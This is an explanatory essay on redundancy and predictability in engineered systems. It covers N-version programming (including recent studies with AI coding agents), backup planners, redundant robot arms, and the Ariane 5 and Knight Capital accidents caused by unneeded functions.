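Voting was still useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three, about an 18-fold improvement. If equally reliable programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 500-fold. The two camps were therefore partly answering different questions. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless, but they warned against relying on it where lives depend on extreme reliability, such as the one failure per billion flight hours that American regulators expect of critical aircraft systems.

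### The same experiment with AI programmers

Coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct software, have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with 23 models running in five agent systems. They gave each model the original specification and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust, 69 in all. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were run on the million inputs, where 27 never failed. The other 21 again failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

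| Programs | Number | Expected coincident failures | Actual coincident failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |
| All together | 48 | 115 | 429 |

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but that is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, yet a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program that makes this mistake can wrongly report that the points do not fit.

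Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or came from different agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems (55 per cent) and 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65 per cent). This suggests that mixing agent systems has at most a small benefit.

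Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. The worst program accounts for more than half of the failures, and without it the average program would have failed only 173 times. Voting nearly always removed the mistakes that only that program made, but it could not remove a mistake that two members of a trio shared. One simple explanation that fits the published counts is that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Two or more of those 18 would then form a majority in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios, and the average trio would fail 131 times,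 as the researchers found. Voting was good protection against picking a bad program by chance, but a designer who had tested thoroughly enough to find one of the 27 faultless programs would have done better.

A single specification might be unusual, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a wider study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that could not pass three basic tests. On ordinary test inputs, 66 per cent of the pairs they compared failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure rose to 72 per cent, as one would expect if hard inputs cause the overlap.

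On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time. Voting raised this to 90 per cent with three programs and 91 per cent with five. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 95 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues measure the benefit of voting as the share of that possible gain it achieves. They compare groups of programs that all share one ingredient with groups in which that ingredient varies.

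| Ingredient | Share of possible gain when all three programs use the same one | Share when they are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made hardly any difference. But no mixture beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98 per cent of the time on its own. The best pairing was right 97 per cent of the time.

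Some of the apparent diversity was also superficial. On one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same flaw. They used totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged.

The twelve models were much weaker than the best available in 2026, and contest problems have clearer specifications than most real software. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so mixtures of current ones may do better. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, so running one good model three times and taking a vote is a weak form of backup. A designer might do better to use the computing power for a larger model or longer reasoning.

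### A second planner

Voting also requires correct answers to match. That is reasonable for arithmetic but not for a robot choosing what to do, because many plans can achieve the same goals. Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, ruled out voting between planners for this reason. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, describes the robot they built instead, which has two planners, uses one at a time and switches when something goes wrong.

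A simple coordinating program manages the switch. The full design has four ways to detect trouble:

- A timer stops a planner that takes too long.
- An analyser checks each plan before the robot acts on it.
- A monitor notices when an action fails.
- A goal checker confirms whether the robot has achieved what it was supposed to.

After an error, the other planner replans. A planner that has failed may be used again later, because its fault may not matter in the new situation. A second planner can also help when the first misses a valid plan. As Lussier and colleagues explain, designers often give a planner shortcuts that make it faster but may cause it to miss such a plan. A planner with different shortcuts may find it.

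The LAAS group tested a version without the plan analyser on a simulated planetary rover. The rover had to photograph rocks, contact an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point, while avoiding obstacles it did not know about. One planner used a mature description of the task, with positions as coordinates, and the other used a new one, with positions as named places. The researchers introduced 28 different faults into the first description and tested each fault three times in each of 16 combinations of terrain and mission. Adding the second planner reduced mission failures by 41 per cent in the three easier terrains, compared with a rover that had only the faulty planner. The reduction was 29 per cent when the hardest terrain was included, where even a fault-free planner often found no solution. *Fault tolerant planning*, a longer account of the approach, reports no significant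 loss of performance.

The rover with two planners still did worse than a rover with one planner and no faults. Without the analyser, it detected a bad plan only when an action failed, and by then it might have missed a communication window. Late detection reduces the benefit of a spare planner, much as it reduces the benefit of a quadcopter's spare thrust.

The switch also makes the rover's actions harder to predict. Somebody who knows the mission can predict that the rover will try to photograph a certain rock, but to predict its route they also have to know whether and when the first planner will fail, because that determines which planner is in control. Even that may not be enough. Powell and colleagues ran each case three times because small differences in software timing could cause failed tasks and missed goals, even with no faults present.

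### How the method of choosing affects predictability

Spare decision capacity does not have to make a machine less predictable. In the Airbus A320, four computers can control the aircraft's pitch. Each runs two separately designed programs, one to control and one to monitor, and cuts off its own output if they disagree. The next computer in a fixed order then takes over. The computers are of two types, with different manufacturers and processors, and each type has its own two programs, for four pitch-control programs in all. Powell and colleagues add that a limited manual backup remains if all four computers fail. Despite the system's diversity, an engineer who knows which computers have failed can say which one is flying the aircraft.

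The methods differ in what they take for granted and in what an engineer can say beforehand.

| Method | How the machine chooses | What has to be true | Is it clear beforehand who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-out-of-three voting | It takes the majority answer | Units rarely make the same mistake, and correct answers match | Yes, the majority |
| Airbus flight computers | The next in a fixed order takes over | A faulty computer's two programs disagree | Yes, given which computers have failed |
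| LAAS planners | It changes planner after an error | Errors show up in time, and the coordinator works | Only if one can foresee the errors |
| Potential command | The best-informed module leads | Confidence is a good guide to correctness | No, it depends on what the machine senses |

Methods lower in the table require the designer to foresee less. A voting system needs comparable answers, and a fixed order has to suit whatever goes wrong. Potential command has neither requirement, and it can adjust to damage that nobody imagined. But the more the choice depends on the situation, the less an engineer can say about it without knowing the situation. The adaptive methods also rely on assumptions about how well the machine can recognise errors or judge its own confidence. These assumptions are hard to check in advance because they concern situations that nobody listed.

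### When a backup adds failures

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that backups can make a system less safe. Sagan focuses mainly on security at nuclear facilities and gives three reasons. Extra parts can introduce new failures that affect the whole system. People who know there is a backup may do their own work less carefully. Managers who feel safer may take greater risks, much as in Woods's law of stretched systems.

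Simple arithmetic supports the point about extra parts. A vote needs a counter, and if the counter fails once in 1,000 occasions, the trio in the earlier example fails about 13 times in 10,000 instead of 3. If the counter fails once in 100, the trio is no better than a single unit. The trio's advantage also depends on how long it has to run. If units fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, the trio lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single unit, because after one unit fails, both of the others have to keep working. The trio is still the better choice for short missions. Over a tenth of a unit's average life, a single unit fails 9.5 per cent of the time and the trio 2.5 per cent. The advantage disappears at about 70 per cent of a unit's average life.

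Voting can also reduce reliability when the voters are poor. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, five programs from one pairing of weak models were less reliable when they voted than single programs were on average.

Sagan showed that backups can do harm, but not how often. On average, voting reduced failures in each of the experiments with programs described here, and the second planner reduced them too. The points about people do not apply inside a machine, since a planner does not become careless because another exists, but they do apply to the people who build it. Avižienis suggested in 1984 that voting might produce highly reliable software at lower cost from versions that had not gone through verification and validation testing.

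Whether that trade improves reliability depends on how much worse the versions become. Suppose one well-tested program fails 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of each version's failures have causes common to all the versions. If skipping the tests raises each version's failure rate to 2 per cent, a majority vote of three versions fails 0.3 per cent of the time, which is still much more reliable than the single program. If it raises the rate to 5 per cent, the vote fails about 1.1 per cent of the time, and the single program is slightly more reliable.

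## Why do extra joints make a robot's movements harder to predict?

An extra joint in a robot arm can turn whenever the arm moves, whereas a backup computer is usually idle until a fault occurs. Engineers call an arm *kinematically redundant* if it has more joints than its task needs. Placing a tool in space means controlling six quantities, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one to spare. The human arm has the same surplus, which is why you can swing your elbow while your palm stays flat on a table. Elias and Wen (2023), in *Redundancy parameterization and inverse kinematics of 7-DOF revolute manipulators*, explain that this lets a robot avoid obstacles, joint limits, and *singularities*, which are postures where no combination of joint speeds can move the hand in at least one direction.

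Extra joints let a robot arm hold its hand in the same position with many different combinations of joint angles, just as spare rotors let a drone produce the same motion with many combinations of rotor speeds. This flexibility is useful, but it also means that knowing where the hand is does not tell you where the rest of the arm is.

### A flat arm with three joints

Suppose a robot arm moves flat on a tabletop and has three links, each one unit long. Only the hand's position matters, and it has two coordinates, so one of the three joints is spare. Each joint angle is measured anticlockwise from the direction of the previous link, starting from the x-axis for the first. At angles of 0°, 90° and 0°, the first link points along the x-axis, the other two point along the y-axis, and the hand is at (1, 2).

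The hand can also reach the same point with the joints at 90°, −90° and 90°, so that the links point up, right and up. An obstacle at (1, 0.5) blocks the original posture but not this one. The first joint can be at any angle from 0° to about 127° while the hand stays in place.

To control the hand, the software uses the *Jacobian*, *J*, a matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speed at the current posture. In the original posture its rows are (−2, −2, −1), for movement to the right, and (1, 0, 0), for movement upwards. Each column gives the hand's movement when one joint turns alone at one radian per second. The first joint moves the hand left at 2 units per second and up at 1, and the third moves it left at 1.

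If the joints now turn at speeds in the ratio (0, 1, −2), the second joint carries the hand left at 2 and the third carries it right at 2, so the hand stays still for that moment. The outer elbow, which joins the second and third links, swings left at 1.

Every set of joint speeds that gives the hand a desired velocity *v* fits one formula:

joint speeds = *J*⁺*v* + (*I* − *J*⁺*J*)*z*

The first term moves the hand. In it, *J*⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of the Jacobian, which gives the joint speeds that produce *v* with the smallest sum of squares. The second term moves the arm without moving the hand. In it, *z* is any list of joint speeds chosen for another purpose, such as keeping the elbow off a wall. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and *J*⁺*J* picks out the part of *z* that would move the hand. Subtracting that part leaves joint speeds that keep the hand still.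 In this posture, a request to turn only the second joint, at speed 1, becomes (0, 0.2, −0.4), which is in the ratio given above.

Suppose the hand has to move right at one unit per second. The table gives four of the infinitely many ways to do it.

| Speeds of the three joints | Sum of squares | What the outer elbow does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.4, −0.2 | 0.20 | Moves right at 0.4 |
| 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.25 | Moves right at 0.5 |
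| 0, 0, −1 | 1.00 | Stays still |
| 0, 0.6, −2.2 | 5.20 | Moves left at 0.6 |

Someone watching only the hand sees the same movement in all four cases, even though the elbow may move towards a person standing nearby, move away or stay still.

The table also shows how the spare joint helps after a fault. If the third joint locks, the second can move the hand alone at −0.5, and if the second locks, the third can do it at −1. But the controller has to adjust for the fault. If it keeps sending the speeds in the top row, the hand moves at 0.8 with the third joint locked and at only 0.2 with the second locked. If the first joint locks in this posture, the other two can't move the hand up or down, because their links are in line.

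*Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in a Franka arm with seven joints. With one joint locked in place, the arm could not follow its programmed path and failed to open a drawer. A controller that had learned by trial and error to compensate for joint faults could still complete the task, though some faults made it slower. Only this adaptive controller made use of the spare joint, and it moved the arm differently from normal to do so.

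### The hand comes back but the joints do not

The simplest way to control such an arm is to set *z* to zero and always use the smallest joint speeds. The arm is still not entirely predictable, because this formula sets only the speeds of its joints. Its posture is the sum of all its past movements, so it depends on the route the hand took. A similar rule did make the commuter aircraft's controls entirely predictable, because that formula sets their positions directly.

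Klein and Huang (1983), in *Review of pseudoinverse control for use with kinematically redundant manipulators*, found that pseudoinverse control sometimes leads to undesired postures. For a flat arm with three joints, they proved that the hand can trace a closed loop without the joints returning to their starting positions, so the next cycle starts from a new posture.

The effect is small on each lap but accumulates. If the hand of the example arm traces a square 0.1 units wide, going right, up, left and down, it returns to (1, 2) after one lap, but the second joint has shifted by about −0.02° and the third by about 0.05°. After roughly 1,600 laps, the third joint has bent by 45°. The drift slows as the posture changes, and in this example it stops near joint angles of 20°, 35° and 67°. An engineer could therefore work out the final posture, but only for a task that never changes. Tracing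 the square in the opposite direction reverses the drift.

Shamir and Yomdin (1988), in *Repeatability of redundant manipulators*, worked out when a control law returns the joints to their starting posture after the hand traces a closed loop. The order of two small hand movements must not affect the joints' final posture. For example, suppose the hand moves right and then up, and then, starting again from the original posture, moves up and then right. The hand ends at the same point both times, and the joints must also end in the same posture. If this holds for every pair of directions and from every posture in a region without holes or singularities, the joints return to their starting posture after every closed loop in that region.

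*A Comparison of Two Methods for Choosing Repeatable Control Strategies* (Roberts and Maciejewski, 1992) gives the formal version of this test. It uses the *Lie bracket*, which measures the difference between making two movements in one order and making them in the other. To pass, a control law must be able to produce that difference as a movement. Every movement it can produce moves the hand, but the difference between the two orders does not, so the difference must be zero. In the example, the two orders leave the third joint about 0.05° apart, so pseudoinverse control fails the test.

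### Standing beside the arm

Suppose that each link of the example arm is 40 centimetres long and that the hand takes ten seconds to trace its 4-centimetre square. After four and a half hours, the outer elbow's path has shifted by about 15 centimetres. The parts coming off the line are as good as before, but a person who learned in the morning where the elbow passes, and has been leaning on the bench just clear of it, now has less room than they think. Elias and Wen call an elbow that may not return to its starting position "unacceptable in any industrial or mission-critical scenario". Limits on contact force would soften a collision but would not help the person anticipate it.

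Redundant arms can also move suddenly. Designers often use the spare joints for a secondary goal, such as a virtual spring that pulls the joints towards a preferred posture without disturbing the hand. Albu-Schäffer and Sachtler (2022), in *Redundancy Resolution at Position Level*, explain that the spring may have several postures in which it can pull the arm no further. A push from a person or an ordinary hand movement can tip the arm from one of these postures into another, and users then see "unexpected jumps". The spring can also stay stretched without moving the arm, because every movement it could produce would disturb the hand. A slight change of posture can then release it.

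Their simulation of a three-joint arm produced both kinds of surprise. The researchers changed the targets for the hand and the joints and then restored them, but the arm did not return to its original posture. Later they changed the joint target and the arm did not move. The next command to the hand caused a far larger movement than a similar command had earlier. An observer who had seen only the earlier movement would have badly underestimated how much space the arm needed.

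Even an engineer may be unable to find out which rule an arm follows. *Analytical Inverse Kinematic Solution for "Moz1" NonSRS 7-DOF Robot arm* (2025) mentions that one control unit has closed-source code and that information on how the software uses the spare joint is hard to find.

Watching a robot arm makes its movements only somewhat easier to predict. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a study in which 50 people recruited online tried to predict a robot's motion before and after seeing videos of it. Their predictions improved, but not enough to identify the motion reliably, especially when the robot made complex movements with many joints. Watching also made people more comfortable, but many came to trust the robot too much and moved closer to it than was safe.

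### Giving up some of the freedom

One remedy is to add a condition that removes the spare joint's freedom. Roberts and Maciejewski did this for the arm with three unit links by holding a weighted sum of its joint angles constant. The hand's two coordinates and the fixed sum together determine the three angles, so within a suitable region the joints return to the same angles whenever the hand returns to the same position. They chose the weights to keep the control law as close as possible to pseudoinverse control while each joint stayed between 45° and 135°.

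They then had the hand trace a square. Along the first side, their best law needed almost the same joint speeds as pseudoinverse control, but the speeds began to diverge when the hand turned the corner. Roberts and Maciejewski conclude that repeatable laws can match the pseudoinverse accurately only in limited parts of the workspace. Under a repeatable law, the joints must move at least as fast in any posture as they would under the pseudoinverse, and the arm has no freedom left to avoid an obstacle.

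For arms with seven joints, designers often fix or command the *elbow angle*, which is how far the elbow has rotated about the line from shoulder to wrist. This angle is easy to picture, and people who operate robots remotely in space, under water and in surgery use it widely. For a given hand position, hand orientation and elbow angle, the arm has only a finite set of possible postures, and the elbow returns to the same place after each cycle of a repeated movement.

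Measuring an arm's spare freedom as an angle creates a new kind of singularity. The angle is measured from a reference direction, and the usual definition fails when the arm points along that direction or directly away from it. Near those positions, a small movement of the hand can cause what Elias and Wen describe as dangerously large elbow movement. They prove that no way of measuring the spare freedom avoids this problem entirely. Their own definition fails in only one direction, which a designer can point at the arm's base, where the hand never goes.

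A related theorem, which Pavešić (2017) credits to Gottlieb in *A Topologist's View of Kinematic Maps and Manipulation Complexity*, limits any rule that assigns one posture of the arm to each placement of the hand. If the arm's joints can turn full circles, no continuous rule can supply a posture for every orientation of the hand, however many joints the arm has. The rule must leave out some orientations or jump from one posture to another somewhere. A designer can try to confine these gaps or jumps to orientations that the robot's work does not require.

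Making a robot's posture more predictable takes little extra computing time. Lloyd (2026), in *Higher-Order Kinematic Derivatives for Aspect-Preserving Real-Time Numerical Inverse Kinematics*, notes that a solver which always takes the smallest step ends in a posture that depends on its starting guess. Lloyd's remedy is to have the solver also stay as close as it can to a preferred posture. On a seven-joint KUKA iiwa, this raised the time the same solver took for one step along a path from 0.8 to 1.9 microseconds. Starting from an arbitrary posture takes longer, because the fast method may settle on a posture that satisfies the equations but isn't the closest available to the preferred one.

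Albu-Schäffer and Sachtler object that allowing only one posture per hand position defeats the purpose of having extra joints. They describe the spare freedom with additional coordinates. While the controller holds these constant, the arm takes the same posture each time the hand returns to a given position. The controller can change them to move the elbow. They tested the idea on a KUKA iiwa that only had to position its hand, which takes three of the seven joints and leaves four spare. After a long series of changes to all seven coordinates, they set every coordinate back to its first value, and the joints returned to their original angles.

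This keeps most of the flexibility but loses some precision and range. For most tasks, the spare coordinates can't be separated exactly from the hand's, so changing the arm's posture may disturb the hand slightly. The neural network that computes the coordinates was trained on only a 90° range for each joint. The arm is predictable only to someone who knows all seven coordinates, and a bystander can see where the hand is going but has no display of the other four.

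A person can also steer the spare joints. *Adaptive Vision-Based Control of Redundant Robots with Null-Space Interaction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which someone stretched awkwardly over a robot to fetch tools. The arm changed its posture to make room while its hand continued to its target. In another experiment, an operator used an augmented-reality display to guide the body of the arm away from a collision while the hand traced a circle. An arm with only one posture for each hand position could do neither. The person who causes such a movement will probably anticipate it, but someone else nearby may not.

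The same approach suits humanoids. *Human-Like Redundancy Resolution for Real-Time Bimanual Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) describes a robot with two seven-joint arms that copies an operator's movements. The software gives the wrists priority and uses the one remaining degree of freedom in each arm to put the elbow where a human's would be. People know roughly how elbows move, so the resulting posture should be easier to anticipate than one that minimises joint speeds, though this approach rules out postures that might be more efficient.

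### Motion that people can read

A repeatable arm is still hard to work with if people can't tell what it is about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. Their models assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and judge its goal by asking for which goal the movement so far would be efficient.

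Predictability and legibility can conflict. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the robot reaches for the one on the right. The direct path is the most predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the left cup. A legible path swings out to the right early to show which cup the robot is reaching for, but this looks odd to someone who already knew the goal. The swing also makes the path longer and needs clear space beside the cups.

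Exaggerating a robot's motion helps people identify its goal only within limits. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, restricted how far a path could depart from the expected one. People with no experience of the robot identified its goal more easily when the exaggeration stayed within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

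*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that people and robots worked together more fluently when the robot's motion was legible than when it was merely predictable. Motion planned only to do the job could harm coordination and make the work less efficient. An engineer who uses every joint for speed may therefore end up with a slower team. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that other studies have found legible motion can make people feel safer and more comfortable and trust the robot more. But the study with videos showed that how safe people feel can differ from how safe they are.

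Also, even when a robot's reach makes its goal clear, people may not be able to predict where its elbow will go. A seven-joint arm can move its hand along the same path with its elbow high, low or moving between the two. For a person close to the elbow, a repeatable rule for the arm's posture may matter more than a hand path that is easy to read.

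## How does a function that nobody needs come to cause an accident?

A spare function in a program is harder to see than a robot's spare joint. It can run unnoticed for years and do harm only when something around it changes. One such function destroyed the first Ariane 5, a European rocket for launching satellites, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that had no purpose once the rocket had left the ground.

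### A calculation left running

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure how the rocket was tilting and moving. One unit was active, and the other, with identical hardware and software, ran alongside it as a backup. Before launch, each unit had to align itself, using gravity to find which way was down and the Earth's rotation to find north. This works only while the rocket stands still. In flight, the alignment software treats the rocket's movement as sensor error.

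On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers deliberately let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after the units switched to flight mode, as a reserve in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. The launch team could then restart the countdown without repeating the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. This proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the reserve, but the function remained as incidental surplus because engineers wanted Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 to have the same software.

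On the day of the flight, the function was due to run until about 40 seconds after lift-off. The rocket was lost after about 30:

1. One result of the alignment calculation, the *horizontal bias*, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up that speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, as the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found, so the result grew much larger than it ever had before.
2. The standby unit tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a whole number above 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
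3. The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting a failure and shutting down its processor, so the standby unit shut down.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer had nothing to switch to.
5. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
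6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The alignment function would have switched itself off ten seconds later. The second unit gave no protection because both units failed from the same cause. The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover, but the hardware in both units was healthy. The Board points out the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

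### A reserve that crowded out a safeguard

Engineers had looked for this kind of error in advance and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. The Board was told that they did this to meet a maximum workload target of 80 per cent for the unit's computer. Each extra check would have used some of the computing time they wanted to keep spare.

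The engineers left some variables unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had "a large margin of safety". That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. If the horizontal bias rises in proportion to horizontal speed, even a limit four times the highest value on Ariane 4 would have been too low for Ariane 5.

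Spare computing time had a written target that anyone could check, but the spare range of the number rested on an argument that, according to the Board, the volume of documents had hidden from outside reviewers. It is unclear whether three more checks would have pushed the computer's load over the 80 per cent limit. The alignment function also used computing time in flight, so switching it off at lift-off would have freed some capacity as well as preventing the error.

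A realistic test on the ground would have exposed the fault. The project team simulated many complete flights, including flights with equipment failures, but used software substitutes for the two reference units. When investigators ran the real software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

The Board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and, more generally, that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". It also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. The European Space Agency (ESA) accepted all the recommendations, and its *Ariane 501* (1996) lists both changes to the reference units among the corrections.

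The engineers had a sensible motive for keeping the function. The Board presumes that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. Removing a function is also a change that can go wrong.

### A function that came back

The trading firm Knight Capital had such an accident on 1 August 2012. It began when the firm tried to replace a function it had not used for nine years, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

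Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the router. In 2005, the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything started the function, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

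In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

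An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, all mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, managers saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to an automatic stop.

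Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Reverting to an earlier version is often a sensible response to a bad update, but this earlier version contained Power Peg, so orders arriving at those seven servers now activated it too.

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight had reviewed its safety controls the year before, but it mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

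### A million combinations

Each optional function doubles a program's number of on-off combinations, so a program with 20 of them has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take two years. With 30 functions, it would take about 2,000 years.

How much this matters depends on how many functions must have particular settings at the same time to cause a failure. The table shows how often 1,000 randomly chosen tests would miss a failure that depends on the settings of some of the 20 functions.

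| Functions that have to coincide | Share of combinations that fail | Chance that 1,000 random tests miss the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 38% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

Well-chosen tests do better than random ones, and eight are enough to try every pair of the 20 functions in all four on-off combinations. In the first test, every function is off. Across the other seven, each function is on four times and off three times, in a pattern no other function shares. There are 35 such patterns, more than enough for 20 functions. Any two functions are on together at least once, because two sets of four tests cannot fit into seven without overlapping. Because their patterns differ, each is also on at least once while the other is off. These eight tests can still miss failures that depend on three or more functions at once.

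Testers could have found both faults without trying a rare combination. The Ariane units would have failed in any faithful simulation of an Ariane 5 flight, and Power Peg would have failed to stop whenever anyone ran it after 2005. Nobody ran those tests because nobody needed the functions, and engineers usually derive tests from what a machine is supposed to do. Testers must always choose from a huge number of combinations, but in these two cases they left out the dangerous function entirely.

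### Failures that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around unexpected interactions in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarises it. Perrow classifies systems by two properties:

- **Interactions** can be linear or complex. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, distant parts can affect each other in ways that operators do not expect.
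- **Coupling** can be loose or tight. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a decision. A tightly coupled system has little slack and cannot wait, so a failure spreads.

In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will occasionally combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because, though rare, they are an unavoidable result of how the system works. The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It involved four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

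An unneeded function makes a system more complex because other parts can interact with it. Twenty functions form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more. Ariane 5 was also very tightly coupled. The rocket broke up 2.3 seconds after the first unit shut down, too soon for anyone to understand the problem.

Perrow's theory explains how these accidents happened better than it explains whether they had to happen. Perrow holds that in a pure case nobody did anything seriously wrong, which excludes even the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. The Ariane and Knight investigators each identified a fairly ordinary check that would probably have prevented the accident. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) describes Perrow's theory as superseded by later work on how organisations stay reliable and adapt to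 surprises, but describes the idea of a normal incident as still useful.

Perrow also complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same mistake is possible here. Ariane 4 flew with the same alignment function and never had this failure, and Power Peg sat harmlessly on Knight's servers for years. Many other programs contain functions that nobody uses. The two accidents show how such a function can cause a disaster, but not how often this happens.

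### When someone looks for the interaction

An attacker can search for harmful interactions that would otherwise occur only by bad luck. Security engineers use the term *attack surface* for all the points at which an outsider can send input to a system or otherwise affect it. An old file format that no customer uses is still part of the attack surface if the program will open such a file, and removing the function that opens it removes that point of entry.

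But programs can also do things that nobody wrote as functions. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien describes the machine a programmer has in mind as a limited set of states with rules for moving between them. The program simulates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer, which can be in many other states. Dullien calls a state *weird* if it matches neither a state of the intended machine nor a step between two such states. A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state.

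The program then keeps applying its ordinary operations to data that does not fit them. Suppose a fault makes a ticket machine swap the places where it stores the price and the amount paid. Every button works as before, but inserting coins now raises the price, and choosing a more expensive ticket adds to the customer's credit. A customer who worked this out could travel free. In the same way, an attacker's inputs become instructions for a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*.

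Cutting unneeded functions is only a partial defence, because a weird machine gets its instructions from the program's normal operations, including the essential ones. How a programmer implements those operations also matters. Dullien compares two versions of a small program that stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one only for the right password. One version keeps everything in a plain table and searches it from the beginning each time. The other is faster because it uses linked lists, in which each entry records where to find the next.

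Dullien then imagines an attacker who can stop the program at any moment and change a single bit of its main memory. This is enough to steal somebody else's secret from the version with linked lists. Dullien proves that the attacker gains no significant advantage against the version with a plain table, because an ordinary attacker could achieve the same results with at most 10,000 extra inputs, which is very little help in guessing one of about four billion passwords. Both versions do the same job, but the linked lists that make one of them faster also give an attacker more ways to misuse the program. The proof covers a tiny program and a single changed bit, and Dullien considers such proofs extremely difficult for complex systems.

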